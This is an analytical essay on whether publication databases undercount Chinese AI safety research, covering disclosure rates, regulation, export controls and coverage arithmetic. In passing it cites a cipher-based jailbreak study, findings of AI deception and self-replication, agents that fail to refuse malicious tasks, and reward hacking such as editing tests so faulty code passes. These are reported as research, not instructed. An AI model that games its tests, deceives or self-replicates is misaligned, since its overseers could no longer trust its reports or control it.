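Much less safety work would be visible if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three ways a Chinese model with exceptional hacking ability might arrive. The developer could release it with little intervention, or give it first to ministries, then to trusted companies and only later to consumers. The model could also stay inside laboratories and ministries, with the public hearing only rumours. In that last case, there could be a great deal of safety testing that no count of published work would include.

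### Does no disclosure mean no testing?

The SemiAnalysis figure is the share of models tested multiplied by the share of those with published results, and both shares are unknown. If companies tested every model, they published results for 3.6% of them. If they tested a fifth of their models, they published results for 18% of those. If they tested only 3.6%, they published results for all of those. The review doesn't show which of these is true.

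The registration rules narrow this range for one kind of work, the testing of public chatbots. Companies that run these chatbots in China must have tested them for political content, discrimination and the other listed risks, but they published almost none of the results. It is therefore wrong to infer from the lack of published results that they did no such testing.

The lack of published results is stronger evidence that little work was done in the case of tests for catastrophic risk. No Chinese rule requires these tests, Z.ai got an F even after answering the survey, and only three of the nine sets of results available by launch covered cyber or biological capabilities. Good results would also be easy to publish and would help a company win cautious foreign customers. If several companies had done thorough tests, at least one would probably have publicized the results.

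Companies may have reasons not to publish their safety test results. A company that reported a dangerous capability could attract attention from Chinese regulators or give Washington another argument for restrictions. Details of a biological-risk test can also be hazardous. But these reasons apply much less to ordinary tests of whether a model resists jailbreaks, which companies could publish as a percentage. The lack of published jailbreak results is therefore better evidence of weak testing than the lack of published biological-risk results.

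Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* handles this uncertainty well, because its criticism holds whether or not DeepSeek ran unpublished tests on V3.2. The article says that it is unclear whether DeepSeek tested the model, and that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But it argues that somebody needs to notice when an open-weight model does become dangerous, and that outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek is checking.

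### Does required testing mean serious safety research?

Tse has argued in *Time* magazine that China is taking AI safety seriously, and compulsory testing before launch is fair evidence for this. Every company with a public chatbot has to employ people who write risky questions and judge the answers. Their skills carry over to other safety work, because getting a model to refuse 95% of one set of questions without refusing more than 5% of another is a technical problem that safety researchers elsewhere also study. DeepSeek's risk control system for R1 probably owes something to these requirements.

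Most of the required work is still closer to quality control than to research. A company can meet the standard by adding keywords to a filter until the model passes, without learning why it failed or whether the fix will withstand a determined attacker. Passing also doesn't show that a model is safe in general. Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek all offer public chatbots in China, but when CAICT tested 15 of their models for help with malicious code, it rated two high risk.

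An estimate of Chinese safety research therefore shouldn't count the hundreds of registration assessments as missing papers. A few, perhaps from the largest companies, may contain new methods or surprising results, and their absence from the public record would be a loss. Only the companies and the officials who receive the files could say how many there are.

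## Are safety results published differently from capability results?

On the day it released R1, DeepSeek explained how it had trained the model, but it didn't publish any safety results until 240 days later. If Chinese researchers and companies generally publish safety work later than capability work (research that makes models able to do more), databases capture less of their safety work, and China's safety share looks lower than it is. If R1 was an exception, databases miss Chinese safety papers for the same reasons they miss other Chinese AI papers.

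### A comparison that nobody seems to have made

To test the hypothesis, a researcher would compare the safety and capability work that one group of authors, or one organisation, produced in the same years. If the hypothesis is right, the safety work will be more often in Chinese, more often in venues that fewer databases index, slower to appear, or less likely to come out at all.

It is essential to compare safety and capability papers by the same authors. Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine-learning laboratory writes 900 capability papers and 100 safety papers, with 90% of each in English. A policy institute writes another 100 safety papers, 10% of them in English. Overall, 90% of the capability papers are in English but only 50% of the safety papers, even though the laboratory treats both subjects alike. An English-language database would miss a larger share of the safety papers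 because of who writes about safety, not because anyone is reluctant to publish it.

Studies comparing how safety and capability results are published are hard to find, and there may be none. Zheng and colleagues found that OpenAlex has largely stopped indexing CNKI, so it can't supply papers in both Chinese and English. Someone with full access to CNKI would still have to match authors across two scripts, which is hard because very many Chinese researchers share the most common romanised names. The likelihood that a result is released is even harder to measure, since outsiders don't know how many projects an organisation finished and then shelved.

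*The Securitization of Science* (2026) comes closest to testing this question. It compares the titles and abstracts of computer science papers before and after 2018, a turning point in policies that recast scientific ties as a security risk. Worldwide, the papers shifted towards terms associated with both civilian and military uses, while papers with Chinese affiliations shifted away from them. In the Chinese-affiliated papers, use of "spoofing" fell by 89%, compared with 27% globally, and use of "agriculture" rose by 1,580%, compared with 289% globally.

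If Chinese researchers were choosing milder words for the same research, even their English papers could be harder to recognise as safety work. For example, a keyword rule might look for "spoofing", which means fooling a system with faked input. But the researchers may simply have changed subjects. The term "natural language processing" also grew faster in their papers than elsewhere, and it is unlikely to be a euphemism. The study compares China with the world rather than safety papers with capability papers, so it suggests one way a difference between the two could arise but doesn't show that one exists.

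### What academics gain from publishing

Chinese academics have reasons to publish both at home and abroad. In February 2020 the Ministry of Science and Technology told institutions to judge researchers by a few representative papers instead of by how many they had written. In principle, at least a third of these representative papers should come from journals published in China. The ministry also recognised papers at leading conferences, Chinese or foreign, as high-quality work.

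The government supports many English-language journals published in China, so the reform favoured Chinese publishers more clearly than it favoured the Chinese language.

Computer scientists also have a strong incentive to publish in English. The China Computer Federation, their professional body, sorts international conferences into three classes, and many universities use its list when deciding whom to hire, promote or graduate. The top class for AI includes NeurIPS, ICML and ACL, which all publish in English. The federation also ranks Chinese-language journals, so a laboratory can send its experiments to NeurIPS and a survey of the same field to one of these journals.

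All of this applies to safety and capability papers alike. A paper on jailbreaks at ACL earns the same credit as a paper on machine translation, and conferences now accept plenty of safety work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted papers at ten venues, seven in machine learning and language processing and three in ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of those accepted, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The mainstream venues published 97.1% of them. A doctoral student now has much less reason than in 2020 to fear that a safety paper will be hard to publish at a prestigious venue.

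These figures combine authors from all countries and cover only international conferences, so they don't show what Chinese researchers sent to domestic journals instead. Still, given these figures, it is hard to argue that safety researchers have to publish in obscure venues.

Evaluation probably does matter in law and public administration, where Chinese universities rely heavily on an index of mainly Chinese-language social science journals. Scholars in these departments write much of the work on AI governance but few capability papers. Like the policy institute in the invented example, they lower the share of safety writing that appears in English but have little capability work to compare it with.

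### Reporting flaws to the state

Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report security flaws in their own software or hardware to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The rules encourage but don't require independent researchers to report flaws, and they restrict what those researchers may publish. A researcher normally has to wait for a fix before publishing, can't release tools made for exploiting the flaw, and can't give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

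Late in 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

It is unclear whether the rules cover flaws in AI models. They were written for "network products" and don't mention models. A bug in the code that runs a chatbot should be covered. A jailbreak is harder to classify, because a developer can seldom fix it with a patch and may only be able to make it work less often. If officials treated every jailbreak as an unpatched flaw, a researcher might never be free to publish one.

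Two newer databases deal with AI specifically. The first, which CAICT built for the industry ministry, launched on 12 December 2025. According to a notice reposted by Webull, an online broker, CAICT will use it to collect and verify flaws in AI products. The second, the National AI Security Vulnerability Database, began in April 2026 under CNNVD, an older national database of software flaws. Venustech, a Chinese cybersecurity company, announced in September that it was among the first firms chosen to support the new database by reporting and verifying flaws and helping with emergencies. The announcement doesn't mention any duty to report flaws in models. The two databases give companies a new place to report flaws without writing a paper, but they opened too late to explain gaps in data for 2019–2024.

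A flaw reported to the state can still be made public. Z.ai runs a public ledger of flaws in other organisations' software. In August 2026 it listed 2,436 flaws, 1,097 of them rated high or critical. Only 53 were public, as expected if the software's makers were still working on fixes. Of six recent public entries, five had both a Chinese CNNVD number and a CVE number, the international equivalent, and the sixth had only a CVE number.

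Researchers have also continued to publish attacks on AI systems. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, posted on arXiv in 2023 by a team from Tencent AI Lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, showed that people could get around a model's safeguards by talking to it in cipher. In 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University published a flaw in the agent OpenClaw together with a patch. However, GPT-4 and OpenClaw both come from outside China, and a Chinese researcher might think harder before publishing an attack on a Chinese company's chatbot.

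The rules could therefore delay some papers about attacks without affecting papers about defences or most capability papers. This fits the hypothesis, but the published attacks suggest that the effect is small.

### Political sensitivity

Officials treat political content as a top security matter. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, describes an article by Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security. Chen listed six major AI risks and put the threat to political, institutional and ideological security first. He accused "hostile forces" of using generative AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation.

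A team that studies how to keep a chatbot from discussing forbidden subjects has the same reasons to keep its work private as a company with a list of blocked keywords. No similar reasons apply to a paper on making a model better at mathematics.

No direct evidence shows how much research this keeps out of print. The effect on most comparisons would be slight, since few foreign analysts would count such work as AI safety. Losing studies that cover both political content and other risks is more worrying. For example, a company might develop a good way of detecting jailbreaks but test it on political questions as well as on requests for weapons. It would have to remove the political questions to publish, and it might decide that publishing isn't worth the effort.

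### Secrecy and the October 2026 export controls

Government bodies and their contractors have to follow secrecy laws. Since May 2024 these have also covered "work secrets", meaning information that isn't a state secret but could cause harm if leaked. This broad category could easily include a list of weaknesses in models that ministries use. It could equally include a new military application of AI, so secrecy law doesn't obviously hide more safety work than capability work.

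China's newest restrictions, proposed on 16 October 2026, would control exports of 23 AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The ministry took comments until 15 November. Until a final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register certain transfers in advance.

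The exclusion protects work that is already public, but it doesn't settle whether publishing a controlled technique for the first time counts as exporting it. The notice requires registration when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in other cases the ministry specifies. Publishing a paper isn't on this list. For open-source releases, the ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences that would let most exports go ahead as soon as the exporter files. Work on international standards and joint research that uses foreign resources would get similar treatment.

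Two items on the list are close to safety research. The spokesperson said China would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI's help. Safety evaluators study both capabilities. To test whether a model can write working malware, they have to get it to write some, and they may build automated tools to do so. A Chinese laboratory could presumably still publish the model's success rates, but might need permission to share those tools with a foreign partner. A typical capability paper, such as one on training efficiency, wouldn't raise this difficulty unless it involved another listed technology.

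Officials seem at least as keen to protect capabilities. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report that authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. China AI Dispatch's *the silicon curtain*, also drawing on Reuters, adds that officials discussed making leaks of proprietary AI technology a national security offence. If such measures made companies more secretive about how they train models, publication of capability research would fall first. Published work might then overstate safety's share of Chinese AI research, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

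The controls are unlikely to have much effect for now. In the headline of its October analysis, Concordia AI called them "not the end of open weight". The controls also came nearly two years after the last papers in the 2019–2024 Almanac figures, so they can't explain anything missing from those figures.

### What companies gain from publishing

Capability results attract customers, engineers and investors. Safety results are riskier to publish because a failure can end up in the news, while a pass seldom does. R1 is the clearest case because both sets of results came from the same company and covered the same model, so differences between organisations can't explain why the safety results came later.

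One model is a small sample, and although the 3.6% safety disclosure rate in China Economic Review covers hundreds of models, there is no capability rate to compare it with. SemiAnalysis's figures don't include the share of the same models with published coding or mathematics scores. That share would almost certainly be far higher than the safety rate for flagship models, but it might not be for minor variants, which developers often release with little documentation of any kind. Measuring both rates on the same 857 models would be the best available test of the hypothesis for companies.

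Companies publish safety work when it is useful to customers. In October 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team posted the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* on arXiv, in English. It describes openly available models that screen prompts and answers for harmful content in 119 languages. A business that builds a chatbot on Qwen needs such a filter, and a good one makes Qwen more attractive. The report has the same language, venue and format as Alibaba's capability reports.

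Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October 2026 also covered how DeepSeek mitigates reward hacking in agents. An agent that hacks its reward exploits a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by editing a test so that faulty code passes. Safety researchers worry about this because a more capable system could cheat in more dangerous ways. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to prevent it, since customers won't pay for code that only appears to work.

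These cases suggest that companies care less about a result's subject than about how it makes them look. Z.ai advertises thousands of flaws in other people's software, but graders gave it an F on assessing the risks of its own models. Alibaba's safety filter reached arXiv promptly. Results that could show that a company's own product is unsafe are the most likely to be late or missing.

Leading American developers have the same commercial motives but still publish long safety reports with major releases, so those motives alone can't explain the difference between the countries. Customers, regulators and rivals in the United States may expect such reports, while Chinese companies already satisfy their regulator in private.

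### Writing for officials and industry

State institutes choose a language and format to suit their readers, most of whom work at Chinese companies. These readers need to know which rules apply to them and what other companies do, and a conference paper in English would serve them badly. In the preface to its January 2026 review, CAICT says that industry urgently needs a comprehensive framework for action.

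Audience also affects how much detail CAICT releases. In February 2026 it launched AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which added tests for deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. *AI Safety in China* notes that the categories CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks. CAICT's first results of 2026 covered agents that run on people's own devices. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. As before, CAICT didn't identify the systems. Participating companies can learn their own scores, and officials can see general trends, without a public ranking that might discourage companies from taking part.

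The same people often write for several audiences. Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Lab, which publishes widely in English, and since March 2026 he has chaired TC260's AI safety working group, which drafts standards for use in China. Zhang Taolüe, a law scholar at Tongji University, wrote with Liao Huijiao about how China should assess the risks of open-source models. Zhang had earlier co-authored an article in the American journal *Science* about open-source governance more generally. Both men seem willing to address foreign readers when the subject concerns those readers.

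Some state-linked bodies write with foreign readers in mind. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, expect the China AI Safety and Development Association to influence discussion of frontier risks both in China and abroad. The difference in audience explains why a test report for industry is in Chinese and a governance framework comes with an English translation, although both are about safety.

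### Safety papers posted in the open

Chinese universities and state-backed laboratories regularly post safety papers on arXiv, including some on very sensitive risks. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab posted *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which assesses recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, and AI systems that copy themselves or collude.

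Unlike CAICT, the laboratory named the models it tested. It set two thresholds for each risk. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one that crosses the "red line" should not be developed or deployed further. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and a few reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

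Shanghai AI Lab has published at least some of its capability and safety research in the same language and the same repository. It posted English reports on two of its models, InternVL3 and Intern-S1, on arXiv in April and August 2025, and an English paper on AgentDoG, its monitor for AI agents, in January 2026.

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai posted *Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention*. They reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could make working copies of themselves. If Chinese authorities or universities discouraged English papers on loss of control, this would have been an obvious one to stop.

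Cooperation with a company doesn't rule out publication either. When OpenClaw caused concern in early 2026, Tsinghua University and Ant Group published a security framework that divides the agent's operation into five layers, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool for auditing OpenClaw.

Published papers don't show what laboratories kept private. Shanghai AI Lab may have run tests it considered too dangerous to describe, and a less prominent laboratory might feel less free to publish. But the examples rule out the strongest version of the hypothesis, that Chinese institutions as a rule keep safety findings from foreign readers.

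### Academics, companies and state bodies

Academics in technical fields probably publish safety results in much the same way as capability results. They can post both kinds of paper in the same repository, submit them to the same conferences and get the same credit for them. A reasonable starting assumption is that arXiv covers their safety papers about as well as their capability papers. Papers on attacks may be an exception, and researchers outside the leading groups could behave differently. Governance scholars write in Chinese more often than technical researchers do, but that reflects their field and readers.

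Companies probably publish safety tests of their own models later than capability results, or not at all. R1 is the only case here with dates for both, so the size of the difference is unknown. The pattern doesn't hold for all company safety work, as Alibaba's filter shows. An analyst who counts papers may therefore find a fair amount of company research on safety methods but almost nothing about how safe the companies' products are.

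Among state bodies, Shanghai AI Lab publishes like a university, so the conclusion for academics applies to it. CAICT and TC260 publish much of their safety work as reports and standards for Chinese readers, and CAICT withholds some of its results. It is unclear whether they treat capability work differently. CAICT also tests what models can do, so a practical first step would be to compare the language, detail and timing of those reports with its safety reports.

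## How far do the gaps distort comparisons between countries?

Missing papers affect counts, shares and growth rates differently. If ETO misses half of China's safety papers, its count for China is half what it should be. The share of China's AI papers that are about safety may still be right, if ETO also misses half of China's other AI papers. The growth rate of China's safety papers will be wrong only if the proportion missed changed over time.

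### Counts

Suppose Chinese authors wrote C safety papers and American authors wrote U. A database covers a fraction c of the Chinese papers and u of the American ones, so it holds cC and uU papers, and

observed ratio = cC ÷ uU = (C ÷ U) × (c ÷ u)

The observed ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the coverage rates.

ETO counted 6,772 papers from China and 11,829 from the United States for 2019–2024, a ratio of 0.57. Assuming ETO found every American paper, the two countries published the same number if it missed 5,057 Chinese papers and so found only 57% of them. If it missed more than that, China published more.

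The two AI Index editions provide a rough check on whether 57% is plausible. Adding Chinese keywords raised the ratio of Chinese to American AI journal articles from 2.3 to 4.0, which implies that the English-only search had a relative coverage of 58%. The ratio for conference papers barely changed, so relative coverage there was close to 100%.

How far the gaps distort the safety comparison therefore depends on where Chinese safety papers appear. If all 6,772 were journal articles, the same correction would raise China's total to about 11,800, almost exactly the American figure. If 40% were journal articles and the rest conference papers or preprints, the total would be about 8,800, or three-quarters of the American figure. These totals may be too low because CSET still had CNKI's records for both editions, while ETO no longer has them.

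The six-year totals also don't show how quickly China has been catching up. If both countries' output grew at a steady annual rate between 2019 and 2024, ETO's growth figures imply about 2,100 Chinese papers and 2,500 American ones in 2024. The countries would be level that year if ETO found 85% of the Chinese papers, and China would be ahead if ETO found a smaller share.

However, classifier errors probably inflate China's count more than the American one. In ETO's test, 27% of the articles that the model flagged as safety were about something else. If that rate held for all 56,000 safety articles, about 15,000 would be mistakes, or 0.8% of the roughly 1.8 million AI articles in the Almanac. If those mistakes were spread evenly across AI articles, about 3,700 would be in China's count and 2,100 in the American one, because China has far more AI articles. Removing them would leave about 3,100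 Chinese papers and 9,700 American ones, and the countries would be level only if ETO found 32% of the Chinese papers. This is an extreme case, because the test set had many borderline papers and real mistakes probably cluster in subjects close to safety.

### Safety share

The arithmetic for shares is simplest with odds, meaning the number of safety papers divided by the number of other AI papers. Suppose a country's authors wrote S safety papers and A other AI papers, and a database covers fractions s and a of them. Then

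observed odds = sS ÷ aA = (S ÷ A) × (s ÷ a)

If the database covers both kinds of paper equally well, s ÷ a is 1 and the share doesn't change. For example, doubling both of China's totals would give 13,544 safety articles among 919,864 AI articles. That is still 1.5%, but China would then have more safety articles than the United States.

In 2024 Semafor reported ETO's finding that 5% of American AI papers from 2017–2021 were about safety, compared with 1% of Chinese ones. If the true shares were equal, and ETO covered American safety papers as completely as other American AI papers, the share it covered of other Chinese AI papers must have been 5.2 times the share it covered of Chinese safety papers (5/95 divided by 1/99). For example, if it covered 60% of the other Chinese papers, it would have covered less than 12% of the safety papers.

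The current Almanac gives a smaller gap. ETO counts 459,932 AI articles from China and 261,681 from the United States for 2019–2024, so safety articles make up 1.5% of the Chinese total and 4.5% of the American total. The odds that an article is about safety are 3.2 times as high for the United States, down from 5.2 times in the older data. Rounding might explain the whole drop. If ETO rounded the older shares to whole percentages, the earlier figure could have been anything from about 3.1 to 11.6.

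If ETO already had all of China's other AI papers, it would need to have missed about 14,700 Chinese safety papers to close even the smaller gap, more than twice as many as it found. If it had only half of those other papers, it would need to have missed about 36,000 safety papers, more than three times the American count.

Coverage varies greatly between subjects. *Does the Web of Science Accurately Represent Chinese Scientific Performance?* compared Web of Science with VIP, a Chinese database of about 14,000 journals. For 2008–2015, VIP had 29.9 million papers and Web of Science had 1.45 million with a Chinese address. Across 115 disciplines, the number of papers in one database had almost no correlation with the number in the other (r = 0.01). Safety papers and other AI papers could therefore have quite different coverage rates. But to close the gap, the rate for other AI papers would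 have to be at least three times the rate for safety papers, and Chinese academics in technical fields seem to publish both kinds in much the same places.

### How CNKI could lower China's safety share

Adding Chinese journals would almost certainly raise the count of China's AI safety papers. It would raise safety's share of China's AI papers only if more than 1.5% of the added AI papers were about safety.

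If ETO added 300,000 Chinese AI papers and 0.5% of them, or 1,500, were about safety, China's count of safety papers would rise by 22%, to 8,272, but its safety share would fall from 1.5% to 1.1%. If the additions doubled the number of Chinese AI papers, about 7.6% of the added papers would have to be about safety for China to match the American share. That is well above the American average, and unlikely for a collection that includes so much work on smart mines and public administration.

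ETO's English-language data already contain a lot of applied Chinese work. State Grid, China's main electricity company, has 1,834 AI articles, slightly more than the search company Baidu. State Grid's articles average only ten citations each and are presumably mostly about running a grid. Some of the missing papers also come from organizations that apply AI in their own work. For example, CSET found that authors at the Ministry of Public Security published more AI research in Chinese than in English in 2010–2020.

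The shares for individual organisations suggest how much this mix matters. They come from dividing ETO's safety counts by its AI counts:

| Organisation | AI articles | Safety articles | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 2,673 | 241 | 9.0% |
| Amazon | 2,456 | 194 | 7.9% |
| Meta | 1,746 | 124 | 7.1% |
| Microsoft | 4,641 | 326 | 7.0% |
| Tencent | 3,410 | 162 | 4.8% |
| Baidu | 1,809 | 76 | 4.2% |
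| Tsinghua University | 14,290 | 588 | 4.1% |
| Alibaba | 3,663 | 125 | 3.4% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 25,877 | 494 | 1.9% |
| All American organisations | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% |
| All Chinese organisations | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% |

All of these organisations are among ETO's largest producers of safety papers, so their shares are likely to be above average. Even so, Tsinghua and Tencent are close to the American national figure. China's low share seems to come partly from the many institutions that use AI for other purposes, and including CNKI would probably add more of them. The American companies still have higher shares than the Chinese ones, so the mix of institutions is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

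### Growth

A move from Chinese to English can look like growth. Suppose Chinese researchers write 1,000 safety papers in both 2019 and 2024, but the number with English abstracts rises from 300 to 600. An English-language database would show growth of 100% when output hadn't changed. If G is true output in the last year divided by true output in the first, then

observed growth factor = G × (coverage in the last year ÷ coverage in the first year)

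ETO's count of Chinese safety papers grew by 365%, a factor of 4.65, and its count of American ones grew by 66%, a factor of 1.66. If actual Chinese output grew no faster than American output, coverage of Chinese papers must have risen at least 2.8-fold. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 36% or lower.

It is plausible that Chinese researchers have shifted some of their publishing towards English. The study of Web of Science and VIP mentions this as a possible reason for part of China's earlier growth in international databases. If the share of Chinese safety papers covered rose from 50% to 70%, their true growth would be 232%, not the measured 365%. That would still be three and a half times the American rate.

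ETO's figures for AI as a whole provide a stricter test. Chinese AI output grew by 119% and American output by 35%. Even if all of China's growth came from researchers switching to English, and safety researchers switched at the same pace, China's real safety output would still have grown by 112%, compared with 66% in the United States. Switching could explain the whole difference only if safety researchers switched much faster than other Chinese AI researchers.

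Two other effects could make Chinese growth look too slow. The 2020 reform that encouraged researchers to publish in China-based journals may have moved some papers out of international databases. Databases also add recent papers late, and the Emerging Technology Observatory warns that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete. If databases add Chinese papers later than American ones, the final year's count will understate China's output more than America's.

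Changes in the sources are a bigger problem for comparisons over longer periods, but the period ETO currently covers for AI safety research starts in 2019, after CNKI papers had largely disappeared from OpenAlex.

### When the method changes the leader

Schoeberl and colleagues' figures show how much a China–US comparison can depend on the collection of papers. On arXiv, 25% of papers had an American affiliation and 9% a Chinese one. At leading AI conferences, the figures were 45% and 25%. In CSET's merged corpus, which still included CNKI, 13% had an American affiliation and 39% a Chinese one. These collections cover different subjects, so language isn't the only reason for the reversal. The arXiv figures are also weak evidence about countries, because 35% of the papers had no known country.

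Even two large international indexes can differ in which Chinese journals they cover. *The Journal Coverage of Web of Science and Scopus* (2015) found that only 21% of Chinese journals in natural science and engineering were in both databases, compared with 78% of journals from Singapore.

Comparisons also depend on how analysts identify AI papers. When Schoeberl and colleagues applied four methods to the merged corpus, China's share of AI papers ranged from 35% to 44%, while the American share stayed at 13–14%. Results can also differ by subfield, and CSET's *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* warns that measuring AI as a whole would hide an American lead in natural language processing.

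CSET tested several of these choices together by comparing its results with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. ASPI's method comes from Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues (2023), in *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*. Both organisations looked at highly cited papers from 2018–2022, but they made four different choices:

| | CSET | ASPI |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Six merged sources, including CNKI | Web of Science |
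| How it found papers | Software that assigns fields of study | Keywords in titles and abstracts |
| Credit for joint papers | Full credit to each country | Credit divided among authors |
| "Highly cited" | Top tenth within a subject field | Top tenth of the papers its keywords found |
| Leader in machine learning | United States | China |
| Leader in natural language processing | United States | Roughly level |

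China did better in ASPI's analysis than in CSET's, even though only CSET had CNKI, so missing Chinese-language papers can't be the main cause of the disagreement. Other choices must have outweighed any effect of CNKI, at least for highly cited papers. CSET changed all four choices at once, so its comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

Comparisons between countries probably depend partly on how joint papers are credited. If a paper has four authors in China and one in the United States, CSET gives each country one paper, while ASPI gives China 0.8 of a paper and the United States 0.2. Such papers are common. According to CSET, 28% of highly cited AI papers with an American author in 2021 also had a Chinese one.

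Newer figures differ even more. ASPI's 2026 update, which covers 2021–2025, shows China overtaking the United States in natural language processing. In machine learning, it shows the leading country publishing more than three times as much highly cited research as the next. ETO's Almanac shows a much smaller Chinese lead for AI as a whole in 2019–2024, with 59,577 highly cited articles to 43,026, or 1.4 to one. The two sources cover different subjects and years, but a reader could easily take both as measures of who leads in AI.

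No one seems to have repeated CSET's exercise for AI safety. Safety research has less settled boundaries than machine learning, so the choice of method could matter at least as much.

### Safety work that databases miss outside China

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that ETO finds every American safety paper, which is certainly wrong. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten companies with the most safety articles in the Almanac. Baidu is tenth with 76, so OpenAI and Anthropic each have at most 76 for the six years, fewer than the 93 from Robert Bosch, a German engineering company.

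OpenAI and Anthropic do far more safety work than those numbers reflect. They publish much of it on their own websites, including in system cards, which are released with a model and describe its tests and safeguards. Semafor noted in 2024 that big technology companies were publishing fewer research papers and keeping most breakthroughs private. If ETO's coverage of American safety work fell from 90% to 75% between 2019 and 2024, that work would have grown by 99% instead of the measured 66%. The gap with China's growth would be smaller but still large.

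Government test reports are missing too. In July 2026 CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on an American government website. The model refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but none of the ten tasks that involved developing working exploits. CAISI also noted that Z.ai had reported no safeguard results. An analyst would assign this report to the United States because an American agency wrote it, even though its safety evidence is about a Chinese model.

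A hundred more system cards and government reports would raise the American total by less than 1%. Britain's total is only 2,471, so a hundred British reports would raise it by 4%.

Blog and forum posts could matter more because there are so many. Researchers discuss AI safety on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, often in long technical posts that never become papers. *TAI safety research*, a dataset of work on the safety of very powerful AI, includes such posts. In one, published on the Alignment Forum in 2020, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI system could be malign even if it only follows fixed rules and never searches for a plan. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* is a LessWrong post about another database, and its author has been working on a way to include forum and blog posts.

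Suppose American authors had written 3,000 posts and reports that met ETO's definition but weren't in its sources. The American total would be 14,829, and ETO would have found 80% of it. China's total would equal that if ETO had found 46% of Chinese papers, compared with 57% if American coverage is complete. A fair comparison would also have to include Chinese blog posts and WeChat articles of similar quality, which could raise the 46% figure again.

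Nobody can do this calculation for work that stays inside laboratories. The Emerging Technology Observatory says it has no way of knowing how much unpublished research exists or how including it would change the Almanac. This applies equally to an unreleased jailbreak study at OpenAI and one at ByteDance. An analyst who adds an allowance for hidden Chinese work but none for hidden American work is assuming that the data undercount China more than the United States.

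### Which conclusions survive?

The best available evidence on coverage concerns AI as a whole. If China produces about as many machine-learning papers in English as in Chinese, as Ish and colleagues inferred, an English-language database that missed all the Chinese-language papers would cover about 50% of the total. Conference papers have relative coverage close to 100%. Safety papers probably fall between the two, perhaps at 50–90%, although no one has measured this. The table shows the number of Chinese safety papers for each American one at different coverage rates.

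| Coverage of Chinese papers | If American coverage is 100% | If American coverage is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 75% | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 57% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| 40% | 1.43 | 1.14 |

Under most plausible estimates, the United States published more safety papers than China in 2019–2024, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The Almanac reports a lead of 1.7 to one. The true ratio could be closer to two to one, or China could have a small lead. For 2024 alone, the data aren't good enough to tell which country published more.

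The finding that China has a lower safety share than the United States is much more reliable. If ETO covered Chinese safety papers only half as well as other Chinese AI papers, China's true share would be 2.9%, still well below the American 4.5%. The conclusion that Chinese safety output grew faster also holds, although the true growth rate may be far from 365%.

The American lead in highly cited safety papers, 1,643 to China's 916, is probably a reliable measure of international influence, because papers that appear only in Chinese journals are seldom cited enough abroad to reach the top tenth. But international databases also miss many citations in Chinese journals, so the lead is a poor guide to which papers Chinese engineers and officials use.

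The safest conclusion is that China leads in AI papers overall, because missing Chinese papers can only make its lead look too small. *The Emergence of China as a Leading Nation in Science* (2009) made the same argument about science in general. The lead also holds under a much narrower definition of AI. An analysis described in UKSG's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* found only 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024, about a fifth of the Almanac's annual average, but China's output still matched that of the United States, Britain and the European Union combined.

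## How can the missing work be found and counted?

A small team that reads Chinese could measure how many Chinese safety papers the English-language databases miss. It would collect AI safety papers from Chinese databases, then look up each one in OpenAlex or another of the MAC's sources.

The team should use the same years, definition of AI safety and rule for assigning papers to countries as ETO's Almanac, so that the results can be compared. It should publish these choices before searching, to show that it didn't adjust the definition to get a bigger number.

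### A bilingual list of search terms

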